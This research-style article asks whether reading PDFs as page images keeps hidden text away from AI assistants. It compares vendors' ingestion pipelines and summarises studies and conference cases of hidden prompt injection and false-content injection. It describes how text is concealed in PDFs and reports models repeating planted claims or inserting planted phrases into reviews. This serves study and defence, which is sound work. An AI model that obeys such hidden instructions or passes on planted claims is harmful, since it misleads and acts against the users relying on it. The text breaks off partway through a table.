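# Reading PDFs as page images: does it protect AI assistants from hidden text?

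## What does an assistant receive when it is given a PDF?

The Portable Document Format (PDF) is designed to make documents look the same on every screen and printer. Adobe developed it in the 1990s, and the International Organization for Standardization has published its specification as ISO 32000 since 2008. Contracts, invoices, scientific papers and CVs are often sent as PDFs. People now ask AI assistants to summarize many of these documents, answer questions about them or use them to screen job applicants.

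A PDF can hold text that software finds but a person looking at the page does not see, and some authors have hidden text this way for AI systems to find. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes hidden instructions in CVs, theses and preprints. Several of the instructions in preprints were meant to get a favourable review if a reviewer consulted an AI model. Many assistants now look at an image of each page. How far this limits them to what their users see depends on what reaches the model, and therefore on how a PDF stores its text.

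### Displaying a page and extracting its text

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands that select a font, move to a position and paint shapes from the font, called glyphs. The commands identify each glyph by a code number, which need not correspond to a letter. Allison (2022), in *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)*, examines a one-page file that Microsoft Word produced from the words "Hello World!". The code for the first glyph, read as an ordinary character, is an exclamation mark. The screen shows an H because the font inside the file has an H under that number. To recover the letter as text, software has to look up the code in a separate table in the file that pairs codes with characters.

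To display (render) a page, a PDF viewer needs the shapes of the glyphs, while a text extractor needs a table of the characters they stand for. Each can ignore the data the other needs. Wyatt (2022), in *Understanding UTF-8 in PDF 2.0*, calls it a very common misunderstanding that PDF stores page text as Unicode, the universal numbering of characters. Reliable extraction may depend on whether the program that made the file recorded which character each glyph stands for.

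In its clause *Extraction of Text Content*, the ISO standard distinguishes the meaning of text from its rendered appearance and lists, in order of priority, where software should look for the meaning. If none of these places yields a character, the software may choose one. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the standard does not require the extracted text to match the rendered page. They do not regard this as a defect. Extracting text separately serves search, copying and accessibility tools, and the format predates the practice of feeding documents to language models.

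The extracted text can differ from the visible page without anyone intending it. Allison describes a 2002 conference paper that looks normal on screen but turns into gibberish in a standard extractor, because the file lacks a usable table of characters. Allison then ran optical character recognition (OCR), which recovers text from an image, and got readable text with a few errors. Some files also omit the spaces between words or store text in an order unrelated to reading order, so the extractor has to infer the spaces and the order from the text's position on the page.

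The *text layer* is the set of characters that software can extract from a PDF, whether or not a person can see them. The *page image* is the picture that rendering a page produces. *Hidden text* is text in the text layer that a person can't see in the page image.

The simplest way to hide text is to make it white on a white background. A reader can't see the letters, but an extractor still picks them up because it reads character codes and does not usually compare colours. PDF also has several modes for drawing glyphs, such as filling them in or tracing their outlines, and one mode that does neither, which leaves the text invisible. That text stays in the file, and Murray notes that a user can still select it in a viewer.

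Scanners often run OCR on a page and use this no-paint mode to lay the recognized words over the page image, so that people can search and select them. Wermelinger (2025), in *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, names OCR layers, metadata and accessibility features as reasons why invisible content is everywhere in PDFs. Unpainted text is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a service that deleted all of it would leave many scanned documents with no text layer.

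Liu and Ming use the term *extraction gap* for any PDF feature that makes extracted text differ from the rendered page. They catalogue 25, of which 11 hide text. The other 14 change how visible words are extracted, for example by supplying replacement text or scrambling their order.

### Tokens and patches

A language model processes a sequence of tokens. Text tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and they do not include colour, size or position on the page. Unless other software adds that information, the model receives the same input whether a sentence is white or black.

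A *multimodal model* accepts images as well as text. It divides an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and computes visual tokens from them. Like text tokens, these are lists of numbers, and the model processes both in the same sequence. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Claude models use one visual token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels, which makes 39 × 55 = 2,145 visual tokens. Anthropic's standard resolution tier allows only 1,568 per image, so Claude first shrinks the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels, or 33 × 47 = 1,551 tokens. Each patch then covers a square of paper a little over 6 mm wide, enough for a few letters of ordinary print. Other vendors count differently. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024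 patches, which are multiplied by 1.2 to give 1,229 tokens.

The model has to recognize the writing from the pixels, much as OCR does, because visual tokens contain no characters. Text that is unpainted or exactly the same colour as its background changes no pixels, so it cannot reach the model through the page image.

### Three kinds of ingestion

The *ingestion pipeline* is the software that turns an uploaded PDF into what the model receives. It sends the extracted text in *text-only ingestion*, the page images in *image-only ingestion*, and both in *hybrid ingestion*. Different services use different types, and the user usually cannot tell which from the upload button.

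Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on where the content came from, whatever form it arrives in. A pipeline may render each page, run OCR on the image and send the model only the resulting text. Because that text comes from the page image, hidden text drops out just as it does in image-only ingestion. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that typesets untrusted text in black on white and gives the model that picture. The picture shows the typeset text rather than an original page, so if the text had come from a PDF's text layer, any hidden line in it would now be visible to the model.

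### Planted instructions and planted claims

*Indirect prompt injection* means planting instructions in outside content, such as a document, to make a model act against its user's wishes. It is possible because the model receives the user's request and the document in the same sequence and may mistake a sentence in the document for a command. Zhang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for content that the model fetched with a tool, and call an injection "direct" when the user supplied the document.

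In *false-content injection*, the attacker plants false claims rather than instructions, and the model repeats them as facts from the document. Wermelinger gives the example of automated screening of job applications. An applicant might hide an instruction to recommend them, which Wermelinger considers simple to detect. They might instead hide extra experience and grander job titles, which are harder to catch because a CV normally lists experience and job titles.

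A model that repeats a planted claim is still doing what its user asked, which was to report what the document says, and it answers from the text it has. Teaching a model to ignore commands in documents therefore offers no obvious protection against false claims. The usual measure in this field, the *attack success rate*, is the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. That can mean following a planted command or repeating a planted claim, and the difference matters when reading test results.

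Liu and Ming planted false claims and wrong answers. In their summary tests, a trial counted as a success if the model reported the claim as part of the document, but not if it only warned that the file held hidden text. A high success rate in such a test mostly shows that the text reached the model, which had no particular reason to reject it. Zhang and colleagues planted instructions. In their tests with user-supplied documents, an attack succeeded when the model issued a working call to the software function that the attacker had chosen. This requires the model to both receive the text and follow it, so a low success rate alone does not show which step failed. A model that does not follow a hidden instruction in a PDF may still have received all of it, and might well repeat a hidden false figure from the same place.

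### One invoice, ingested three ways

Suppose a bookkeeper receives a one-page invoice with a visible total of €1,840. Another line, in white text on the white page, gives the total as €4,810. This line is a false-content injection. A footer in small but legible print contains a request for AI systems to recommend payment without further checks. This is a *visible injection*, a planted instruction that remains legible in the page image. The bookkeeper uploads the file and asks an assistant how much is due and whether to pay.

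| Ingestion | Visible total, €1,840 | Hidden total, €4,810 | Visible footer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | As text | As text | As text |
| Image-only | In the image | Absent | In the image |
| Hybrid | As text and in the image | As text | As text and in the image |

With text-only ingestion, the model receives both totals but can't tell from their appearance which one the bookkeeper can see. It might report either total or both, and reporting both would puzzle a bookkeeper who can find only one on the page. The table assumes an extractor that passes on all the text, but some extractors omit some kinds of hidden text.

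Image-only ingestion removes the hidden total but not the footer, because any footer a person can read also appears in the page image. We also can't rely on the model to ignore instructions in an image. When Zhang and colleagues gave six multimodal models a single harmless instruction, the models followed it nearly every time, whether it came as text or as an image of text. This result doesn't measure how often models obey a planted instruction that competes with a user's request.

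Hybrid ingestion sends the model the page image along with the full extracted text, so it keeps both the hidden total and the footer. It is therefore no better than text-only ingestion at keeping hidden text from the model. The image does give the model something to check the text against, since the figure of €4,810 does not appear in it. A model that compared the two could notice the discrepancy, but sending both does not by itself ensure that the model compares them.

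### When the extracted text is faithful to the page

Liu and Ming state two conditions that extracted text should meet when compared with what a person can learn from the visible page. *Soundness* means that the text makes no material claim that is missing from the page or contradicts it. *Completeness* means that it omits nothing material on the page. A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction would change the result of the task.

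Materiality therefore depends on what the user asks. The hidden total breaks soundness for a bookkeeper who wants the amount due, but someone who wanted only the supplier's address could get a correct answer from the same file. Completeness can fail without an attacker. Allison's conference paper was readable on the page, but its text turned into gibberish when extracted.

Liu and Ming apply the same conditions to the model's final answer, but we can also apply them to a page image. Hidden text cannot make a page image unsound, because by definition a person looking at the page does not see it, and in the two cases above the image does not contain it either. Completeness is less certain. If the service shrinks the page until small print is illegible, the model may miss an amount that the bookkeeper can read.

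The footer on the invoice violates neither condition. It is visible on the page, so a pipeline that includes it in the extracted text adds nothing, and one that drops it would be less faithful. Liu and Ming exclude injections in visible text partly for this reason, because they study whether the model gets the same document as the user. A pipeline could meet both conditions on every file and still deliver every visible injection intact.

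## Which services send page images, and do they also send the extracted text?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say in their documentation that when developers send a PDF through their main APIs, the model receives both page images and extracted text. Any hidden text that the extractor picks up therefore reaches the model too, and none of the three companies documents a way to leave the text out. Their consumer apps and the cloud platforms that offer the same models have different rules, and some of them drop the page images and keep only the text.

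### The three main APIs

According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system converts each page of a PDF into an image, extracts the page's text and gives Claude both. This applies to all active Claude models. Anthropic describes no setting that omits the text.

OpenAI's approach is similar. OpenAI's *File inputs* explains that the Responses API extracts both text and page images and sends both to any model that can read images, from GPT-4o onwards. Developers can control how finely the model sees the page images by setting "detail" to low, high or auto. Auto means high for GPT-5.6 and later models, and low for earlier ones. According to OpenAI, the setting affects only the images, and the extracted text is still included. Chat Completions, another OpenAI interface that accepts PDFs, has no detail setting.

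If a developer switched from high to low detail to save tokens, the hidden total of €4,810 on the bookkeeper's invoice would stay in the extracted text, while the image of the visible total would become coarser. This would degrade the only part of the input that hidden text can't alter.

Google's *Document understanding* states that Google also extracts the text embedded in a PDF and provides it to the model. This description is easier to misread because the statement appears far down the page, under a heading about Gemini 3. The page begins by explaining that Gemini models process PDFs with "native vision", which goes beyond text extraction, so a developer could easily conclude that Gemini receives only page images.

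Google's *Media resolution* covers both Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. It lists the low, medium and high PDF settings as 280, 560 and 1,120 image tokens, each followed by "+ Native Text". It lists the default as 560 without mentioning text. This is probably an omission, because Google's statement about extraction makes no exception for the default. Resolution is the only control over PDF reading that Google describes.

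Google charges for the page images, and reports those tokens under images, but does not charge for the extracted text. This makes a large amount of hidden text harder to notice. Anthropic charges for both, so a one-page invoice with several thousand hidden words would cost visibly more to process than an ordinary one. On Gemini, the two invoices would cost the same. A single hidden line is too short to stand out on either bill.

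OpenAI extracts only the text from Word documents and presentations, and recommends converting them to PDF if the charts matter. Gemini also reads non-PDF documents as plain text. Converting a Word file to PDF adds page images, but white text in the original can remain in the PDF as white text.

### Google Cloud and the evidence from token counts

Google also offers Gemini through its cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Document understanding* gives the same three image-token figures but does not state whether Google extracts the embedded text. It recommends PDFs with machine-readable text rather than scanned pages, because the model can search and edit such text more easily. This suggests that the model receives the text layer but doesn't prove it, since digital text also makes a sharper page image than a scan.

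Outsiders have tried to answer the question by counting tokens. In *Pricing inconsistencies with Documents/Images*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Markeem sent a one-page PDF to the same model through the Gemini API and through Vertex AI, as Google then called its cloud platform for models. The PDF added 1,180 input tokens on the Gemini API (1,271 with it, 91 without) and 258 on Vertex AI (398 with it, 140 without). Google's documentation gave 258 as the number of tokens for a page.

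A reply in the thread guessed that the Gemini API sent both an image and the text, while Vertex AI sent only an image. This fits the token counts, since subtracting 258 tokens for an image from 1,180 leaves 922, a plausible amount for a page of text. But developers can't tell from a token count what the tokens contain, and the test used flash-002, a model several generations old. Comparing bills might no longer work, now that Google does not charge for extracted text. For current models on Google Cloud, developers are safer assuming that the text layer is included until they have tested it.

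### Apps and cloud routes that keep only the text

How ChatGPT processes a PDF has depended on the user's plan and where they put the file. OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ* explains that ChatGPT Enterprise reads both the text and the visual elements of a PDF attached to a prompt. For PDFs saved as project files, or as background knowledge for a custom version of ChatGPT (a "GPT"), it uses text-only retrieval, in which software searches the extracted text for relevant passages and gives those to the model. On every other plan, according to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, ChatGPT extracts the digital text and discards the images.

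ChatGPT could therefore handle the bookkeeper's invoice in two different ways within the same project. If she attached it to her question, ChatGPT would read its visual elements as well as its text. If a colleague had already saved it as a project file, the model would get only the text, including the hidden total, and would have no image to check it against. Even when she attaches the invoice, the model may not get an image of the full page. OpenAI's FAQ refers to graphs, diagrams and other pictures embedded in the file, and a program could extract those without rendering the page.

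These rules date from June 2026 and may have changed. OpenAI's help-centre address for the visual retrieval FAQ now leads to a broader article, *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*.

In Anthropic's app, Claude reads shorter PDFs attached to a chat visually but gets only the text of longer ones, according to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*. For files saved in a project, Claude gets only extracted text, except for what Anthropic calls multimodal PDFs.

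The least obvious fallback to text was on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several companies. Bedrock has two interfaces for sending requests, Converse and InvokeModel. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* warned that Converse provided only basic text extraction unless the developer turned on citations, a feature that links statements in the answer to passages in the document. Without citations, the model could not see the page.

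According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *PDF support*, a three-page PDF used about 1,000 tokens without citations. With citations, it used about 7,000 because Claude processed each page as both text and image. InvokeModel let Claude read pages visually without citations.

A developer's test, described in the Japanese post *BedrockのPDFサポートについて検証しましたが、、* ("I tested Bedrock's PDF support, but..."), supports this account. The developer turned an Amazon announcement from June 2025 into an image, saved it as a PDF with no text layer, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a summary. Through Converse with citations off, the model replied that the document appeared to be blank. It summarized the announcement through Converse with citations on and through InvokeModel. The test confirms that these last two routes gave the model page images, but it can't show whether they also passed on extracted text,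 because the file had none.

By 28 November 2026, Anthropic had dropped the warning. *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* now mentions only that both interfaces support PDFs. Amazon may have removed the fallback, or Anthropic may have shortened the page. A developer who depends on page images can repeat the Japanese test in a few minutes.

### Routers and local programs

A router gives developers access to models from many vendors through one interface. It adds another place where software may convert a PDF before the model receives it. OpenRouter's *PDF Inputs* says that if the chosen model accepts files directly, OpenRouter passes the PDF on and the vendor's own rules apply. If not, OpenRouter parses the file and sends the model the result.

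OpenRouter also lets developers choose the parser. One option converts the PDF to formatted text. Another, which OpenRouter recommends for scanned documents, runs OCR and can forward up to eight images from the file. If the model doesn't accept images, OpenRouter removes them and sends only the text. OpenRouter does not say whether the OCR engine uses only rendered pages or also reads the text layer, so hidden text may still appear in the output.

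When OpenRouter parses a PDF, it can return the parsed content to the developer along with the model's answer, so the developer can check for text that isn't visible on the page. It has no parsed content to return when the PDF goes straight to the vendor. Developers can also send the parsed content back with later questions to avoid paying to parse the PDF again, but any hidden text in it then goes back to the model each time.

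Desktop programs that run models on the user's own computer also have to convert the PDF first. Even a multimodal model may not receive page images, because the program may extract the text and send only that.

Users can find out what a program sends by uploading two test files. The first is a scan with no text layer. If the model can't read it, the program is probably sending only extracted text. If the model can read it, the program is either sending page images or running OCR. The second file has an ordinary word hidden in its text layer. If the model can report that word, the program is passing on hidden text.

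### What each service documents

The table covers only what vendors and OpenRouter document, without the inferences from token counts. The dates show when the documentation matched the description.

| Service | Page images | Extracted text | User control | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Yes | Yes | No documented way to omit text | 8 Nov 2026 |
| Claude app, PDF attached to a chat | Shorter PDFs only | Yes | No documented way to omit text | Undated |
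| OpenAI Responses API | Yes, if the model reads images | Yes | Detail setting, images only | 18 Nov 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, PDF attached to a prompt | Reads visual elements | Reads text too | Where the user puts the file | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, project files and GPT knowledge | No | Yes | Where the user puts the file | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT, other plans | No | Yes | None documented | June 2026 |
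| Gemini API (Gemini 3 and 4) | Yes | Yes, free of charge | Resolution, images only | 15 and 30 Oct 2026 |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Yes | Not stated | Resolution, images only | July 2026 |
| Claude on Bedrock, Converse without citations | No | Yes | Turning on citations adds images | 26 Oct 2026; warning gone by 28 Nov |
| Claude on Bedrock, Converse with citations | Yes | Yes | Turning off citations removes images | May 2026 |
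| OpenRouter, model accepts files | Depends on vendor | Depends on vendor | Choice of parser | June 2026 |
| OpenRouter, PDF parsed first | Some images, with the OCR parser | Yes | Choice of parser | June 2026 |

### Rendering the pages oneself

The PDF settings that model vendors document all affect the page images. OpenAI's and Google's change the resolution of the images, and the citation setting on Bedrock determined whether Claude received them at all. None of these settings withholds the text layer, so a developer who wants to keep it from the model has to stop sending the PDF.

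The developer's own software renders each page to an ordinary image file, such as a PNG, and sends the images in page order with the user's question. The request must not include the original PDF or any text extracted from it. This is image-only ingestion, because the service has no text layer to extract.

The major APIs accept images as a separate input type, so sending pages as images needs no special feature. *Inference using Converse API*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, shows a message with an image in place of a document. *Visual Analysis with GenAI*, a post on Amazon's community site, uses the technique with Converse, but to preserve charts and tables, not to block hidden text.

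On Bedrock, sending images also avoids a smaller risk from document names. A document sent through Converse has a name, and AWS warns that the model might mistake it for instructions and recommends a neutral one. The images in AWS's examples have no name.

The model now depends entirely on the picture, so the smallest print that matters has to stay legible. Gemini makes this easier by allotting 1,120 tokens to an image by default, compared with 560 image tokens for a PDF. It also offers a 2,240-token setting for images but not for PDFs.

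Hidden text can still reach the model through other parts of an application. If the model can run code and open the original file, it can extract the text layer. A search index built from the extracted text could also return the hidden line in answer to a later question. To prevent this, both the code and the index have to work from the rendered pages too.

Someone using a chat app can't change what it sends to the model, but they can convert the PDF's pages to images and save those as a new PDF with no text layer, as the Japanese tester did. The model can still read the new file if the app sends page images. If the app only extracts text, the model will probably report a blank document, and the user will know that it never saw the page.

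## Does hidden text still reach models that also see the page?

Hidden text still reaches models that also see the page. In March 2026, Liu and Ming sent PDFs with planted false claims to seven commercial AI services, and every service repeated some of them as facts from the document. These included the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs, which according to their documentation give the model page images as well as extracted text. Hidden instructions also get through. The organizers of a large machine-learning conference hid some in the papers they sent out for review, and reviewers who had agreed not to use AI sent back 795 reviews containing the phrases specified in the instructions.

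### How the split-view study worked

Liu and Ming use the term *split-view PDF* for a file whose extracted text differs from its visible page. They looked for possible causes in a machine-readable version of the PDF standard, using a language model to suggest where a viewer and an extractor might disagree. They built 532 groups of test files from these suggestions and ran them through open-source PDF programs. In 72 groups, the programs extracted different text from the same file. Merging groups with the same cause left their 25 extraction gaps. They found no precedent for 14 of these in earlier work on PDFs and language models.

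Eleven of the gaps hide text, three attach different wording to visible words, and three change the order in which an extractor reads them. In another eight, font data is missing or unhelpful, so extractors have to guess at characters that viewers draw correctly.

PDF programs differ widely in how many mismatches they have between the text they extract and the page they display. Of ten programs that can do both, even the best, Adobe Acrobat, had mismatches in 9 cases. PDFium, an open-source library, had them in 22.

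To test whether these differences affected a model's answers, Liu and Ming built each gap into an ordinary-looking one-page document. They opened every file in all ten programs and checked by eye that the planted claim was never visible. For 13 of the gaps, the main test was a news article with a false passage in its extracted text. In one file, the visible article was about a public library reopening after repairs, while the extracted text contained an allegation about the renovation. The prompt asked for a two- or three-sentence summary for a daily news brief and did not mention hidden text. Other trials, covering 23 gaps, asked a question whose answer on the page differed from the one in the extracted text.

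This made 36 combinations of gap and task. Liu and Ming sent each one to each service in ten separate API calls, and counted a gap as getting through if any of the ten succeeded. That standard is lenient, but it made little difference to the results. In the summary trials, a planted claim got through at least once for 69 pairings of a gap with a service, and at least eight times out of ten for 65 of those. Ten calls are too few for a precise rate, though, since even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

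Software first searched the summaries for telltale keywords, and Liu and Ming then read every apparent success. They also ran 1,260 control trials, in which they removed the gap from each file but left the visible page and the prompt unchanged. None of the controls produced the planted claim or answer, so lucky guesses and loose keyword matching don't explain the successes.

### How many gaps got through

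The table shows how many of the 25 gaps got through when Liu and Ming used each vendor's API and web chat.

| Model | API | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 (xAI) | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen-Long (web chat: Qwen 3.5) | 17 | 13 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 12 | 0 |

Gemini 3 has the best API score, with 12 gaps getting through, mainly because none of the font gaps did. But its API let through ten of the 11 gaps that hide text, only one fewer than the APIs of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1. Kimi's API stopped four of the 11, apparently because its file-reading software filters out some hidden paragraphs.

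### Changing the route and changing the model

Liu and Ming found that whether a model repeated a planted claim depended more on the software that prepared the PDF for the model than on the model itself. This suggests that the model's own judgement did not decide the outcome.

Gemini's web chat let none of the gaps through in a one-page file, compared with 12 through the API. This is consistent with the app giving the model only what it can recover from the rendered page, but the protection disappeared with a much longer file. Sonnet 4.6 let more gaps through in Anthropic's web chat than through the API, 19 compared with 15. Liu and Ming ran the web-chat tests by hand, and the Qwen row compares two different models, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

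*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on assistants' memories, uploaded test files to the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini web apps and asked how the files appeared to the model. All three reported receiving the text of a PDF with markers between the pages. Gemini's report is compatible with Liu and Ming's score of zero if the text came from OCR on the rendered pages, which would leave hidden text out. A model's description of its own input is also weak evidence of how the software works.

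The cloud platform can also change the result. When Liu and Ming sent the files to GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure instead of OpenAI's own API, the number of gaps fell from 21 to 17. Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 15 on Amazon Bedrock.

They then kept the route the same and tested three Anthropic models, from the small, cheap Haiku 4.5 through Sonnet 4.6 to the much more capable Opus 4.7. The same 15 gaps got through on all three. If more capable models were better at noticing that a claim was missing from the page, Opus should have scored lower than Haiku. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic prepares PDFs the same way for all its models.

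The number of gaps that worked on OpenAI's models fell from 21 on both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 to 18 on GPT-5.5. The three that no longer worked were text placed outside the page, text shrunk to almost nothing and text squashed to zero height. Azure had stopped the same three with GPT-5.4, along with one of the reading-order gaps. Both companies seem to have started discarding text with an impossible size or position before it reached the model. White text on a white page, which has a normal size and position, still reached GPT-5.5. The hidden total on the bookkeeper's invoice would too, if OpenAI's software treated it the same way.

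With a commercial service, the researchers could only infer from the answer that planted text had reached the model. They could check directly with Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run models on the user's own computer, by reading the input each program prepared. That input contained the planted or altered text for 16 gaps in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. These numbers are close to those for the commercial APIs, which supports the inference that the commercial models also received the text.

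Outsiders can use a test file to detect changes in how an assistant reads PDFs. Liu and Ming made a four-page file from which each of 16 PDF programs extracted a different combination of strings. A company could upload such a file to its assistant from time to time and compare the answers. A change would suggest that the vendor had altered how it reads PDFs, but might not identify the program it now used. The service's own account of which program it uses may also be unreliable. In one test, Kimi's web chat displayed the name of an extraction library but gave an answer that did not match that library's output.

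### Did the page image help at all?

Hidden text got through on all three APIs with documented hybrid ingestion, so adding the page image did not stop it. The image may still have reduced how often it got through, but we can't tell from this study because Liu and Ming did not give the same model the same extracted text with and without the image.

Two of Liu and Ming's results come close to comparing text alone with text and images. If they used an ordinary ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's text-only rule for such accounts already applied in March, then 19 gaps got through on GPT-5.4 with text alone and 21 with text and images. This gives no sign that the images helped, although the app and the API may extract text differently.

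The Bedrock result might be even closer to the missing comparison. The researchers do not say which interface they used, but if it was Converse without citations, Claude received only text on Bedrock, and Sonnet 4.6 had the same score with and without images.

GPT-5.4 may also have received only a coarse image of each page at OpenAI's default setting. A newer model with a sharper image could be better at detecting when a claim in the text is missing from the page.

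When a gap never succeeded, the extractor may have dropped the planted text, or the model may have received it and left it out. Liu and Ming did not count responses that only warned about hidden text as successes, so their counts are a minimum for how often planted text reached the models. Most pairings of a gap with a service either never succeeded or succeeded nearly every time, which suggests that the extractor usually determined the outcome. If the models had sometimes detected the discrepancy, more pairings would have had success rates in between.

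Vendors have since replaced the models in the study. Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven vendors before submitting the paper, and some may have changed their software. The three main vendors still document hybrid ingestion for their current models, so hidden text probably still reaches them. It is unknown which of the 25 gaps still work on those models.

### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

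Liu and Ming did not test hidden instructions, which work only if the model both receives and obeys them. A large real-world trial of hidden instructions took place at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers in 2026.

ICML assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers enforced the ban. They put a hidden instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling any language model that wrote a review to include two phrases. They drew the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted the model's answer into the review form would unknowingly submit both phrases.

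The organizers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. Of these people, 398 were authors who had to review in exchange for submitting, and ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them. The organizers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban. They also checked each flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

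The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues, *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews Generated by Large Language Models*. They tested their statistical procedure on about 38,000 human-written reviews from another conference and found no false positives. The full paper, *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), gives a success rate of 98.6% for its best marker, a made-up citation that the model was to include in its review. Two of the models tested, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna 1.5, can't read images, so the figure is weak evidence about models that also see the page.

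ICML ran its own tests shortly before the submission deadline in January 2026. According to Agarwal and colleagues, success rates were above 80% for most models, "potentially depending on" how some of them read the PDF. The organizers' post doesn't break the results down by model or service, so we can't tell how many failures were due to page images and how many to models ignoring the instruction.

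### Why the 795 reviews can't show how each tool read the PDF

A flagged review is very strong evidence that hidden text reached a model, but we can't tell whether the model also saw the page, because the organizers saw only the finished reviews. The reviewer may have used a service that sends only text, used one that sends both text and images, or copied the whole paper from a PDF viewer into a chat. If the instruction was truly invisible on the page, we can rule out only that the model worked from page images alone for these 795 reviews.

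Reviews without the phrases are even weaker evidence. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed ICML's reviewers after the review process had ended, excluding everyone the conference had caught. Of those who reported being under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model, although ICML had flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews written under it. People who choose to answer a survey may not be typical, but the gap is far too large for the flagged reviews to include most of those written with a language model.

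Among reviewers who were allowed to use language models, 91.5% reported in the survey that they had used one, yet the same test flagged only 2.9% of their reviews. Across both policies, the most common uses were polishing text the reviewer had already written and understanding the paper. Polishing doesn't require uploading the PDF. A reviewer who uploads a paper to understand it may pass the hidden instruction to the model but never paste the answer into the review. The phrases appear only when a reviewer both uploads the PDF and pastes the answer, so the flagged share depends at least as much on reviewers' habits as on how services read PDFs.

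Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method was not hard to get around and that reviewers also had warning, because it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Some respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey called it "already obsolete" because both reviewers and newer models could avoid it. Those are opinions, though, and the survey did not test any models.

### NeurIPS does the same

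The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that another major machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, hid instructions in the papers under review in 2026 for models to use telltale phrases. NeurIPS lets reviewers use chatbots for background research but not upload the papers, which are confidential. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, had shared the method with the NeurIPS organizers.

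Some reviewers found the instructions without using a chatbot. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word for reviewing, and the conversion revealed the hidden text. Auer assumed the authors had planted it and at first rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's version of her own paper.

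When reviewers asked, the committee told them not to penalize the papers. It told The Transmitter that it could not discuss the instructions in detail without making them less effective. By the time of the article, it had not published a success rate or the number of flagged reviews, so the NeurIPS case is another example of the practice without measured results.

### Reaching the model and being obeyed

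*IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the measurements for individual services that the conferences lack. Between January and March 2026, the researchers uploaded papers with hidden instructions to the web versions of five chatbots, testing both an older and a newer model on two of them. The papers came from 12 journals and conferences in fields from security to psychology. Some instructions told the chatbot to refuse to write a review or to give a warning. Others told it to add particular phrases, as at ICML. The researchers tried seven ways of hiding the instructions, including three of their own.

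Some hidden instructions apparently never reached the model. Kimi and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, removed fully transparent text, and the two methods that relied on it never worked on either chatbot. Instructions in a file's metadata failed on every chatbot. The most successful method was one the researchers devised themselves. On average, it got the chosen phrases into 84% of reviews and stopped or replaced the review in 76% of cases.

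One of the older methods that Ma and colleagues tested had inspired ICML's approach. It got the phrases into 16% of reviews on average, and into 12% on ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, far below the figure of over 80% from ICML's own tests. But Ma and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own methods, and ICML used a modified version that it has not published. The choice of chatbots may also matter. Still, ICML's figure may not hold for the services that reviewers actually used.

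After OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, the share of reviews with the chosen phrases fell from 57% to 39%, averaged over all seven methods. For instructions to refuse or warn, the success rate fell from 39% to 19%. The researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5.2 was recognizing the hidden instructions as malicious and declining to follow them. It had to receive the instructions to reject them, so at least part of the drop happened after the hidden text had reached the model.

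The test probably did not involve hybrid ingestion, because ChatGPT discards page images on most plans. But it does show that a company could be falsely reassured if it tested its assistant only with hidden commands. GPT-5.2 had become better at refusing such commands, yet most of Liu and Ming's gaps still got through on the later GPT-5.4.

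## Which does a model believe when the text and the page image disagree?

Models do not consistently favor the text or the page image. When two commands conflict, they follow the one in the text more often than the one in the image. When two facts conflict, the outcome depends on the model, how legible the image is, and which input comes first. The best models often notice a contradiction if the user's question points to it, but giving them both the text and the image does not make them look for one.

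### How the two views can disagree

A hybrid pipeline can meet four kinds of disagreement, and all of them occur in honest files.

| Disagreement | Innocent causes | On an honest invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Text only in the text layer | Picture descriptions for screen readers, switched-off layers, words cropped off the page | A description of the company logo |
| Text only in the page image | Scans without OCR, stamps, handwriting, charts saved as pictures | A "PAID" stamp |
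| Contradictory text | OCR errors, fonts without a usable character table | €1,840 extracted as €1,340 |
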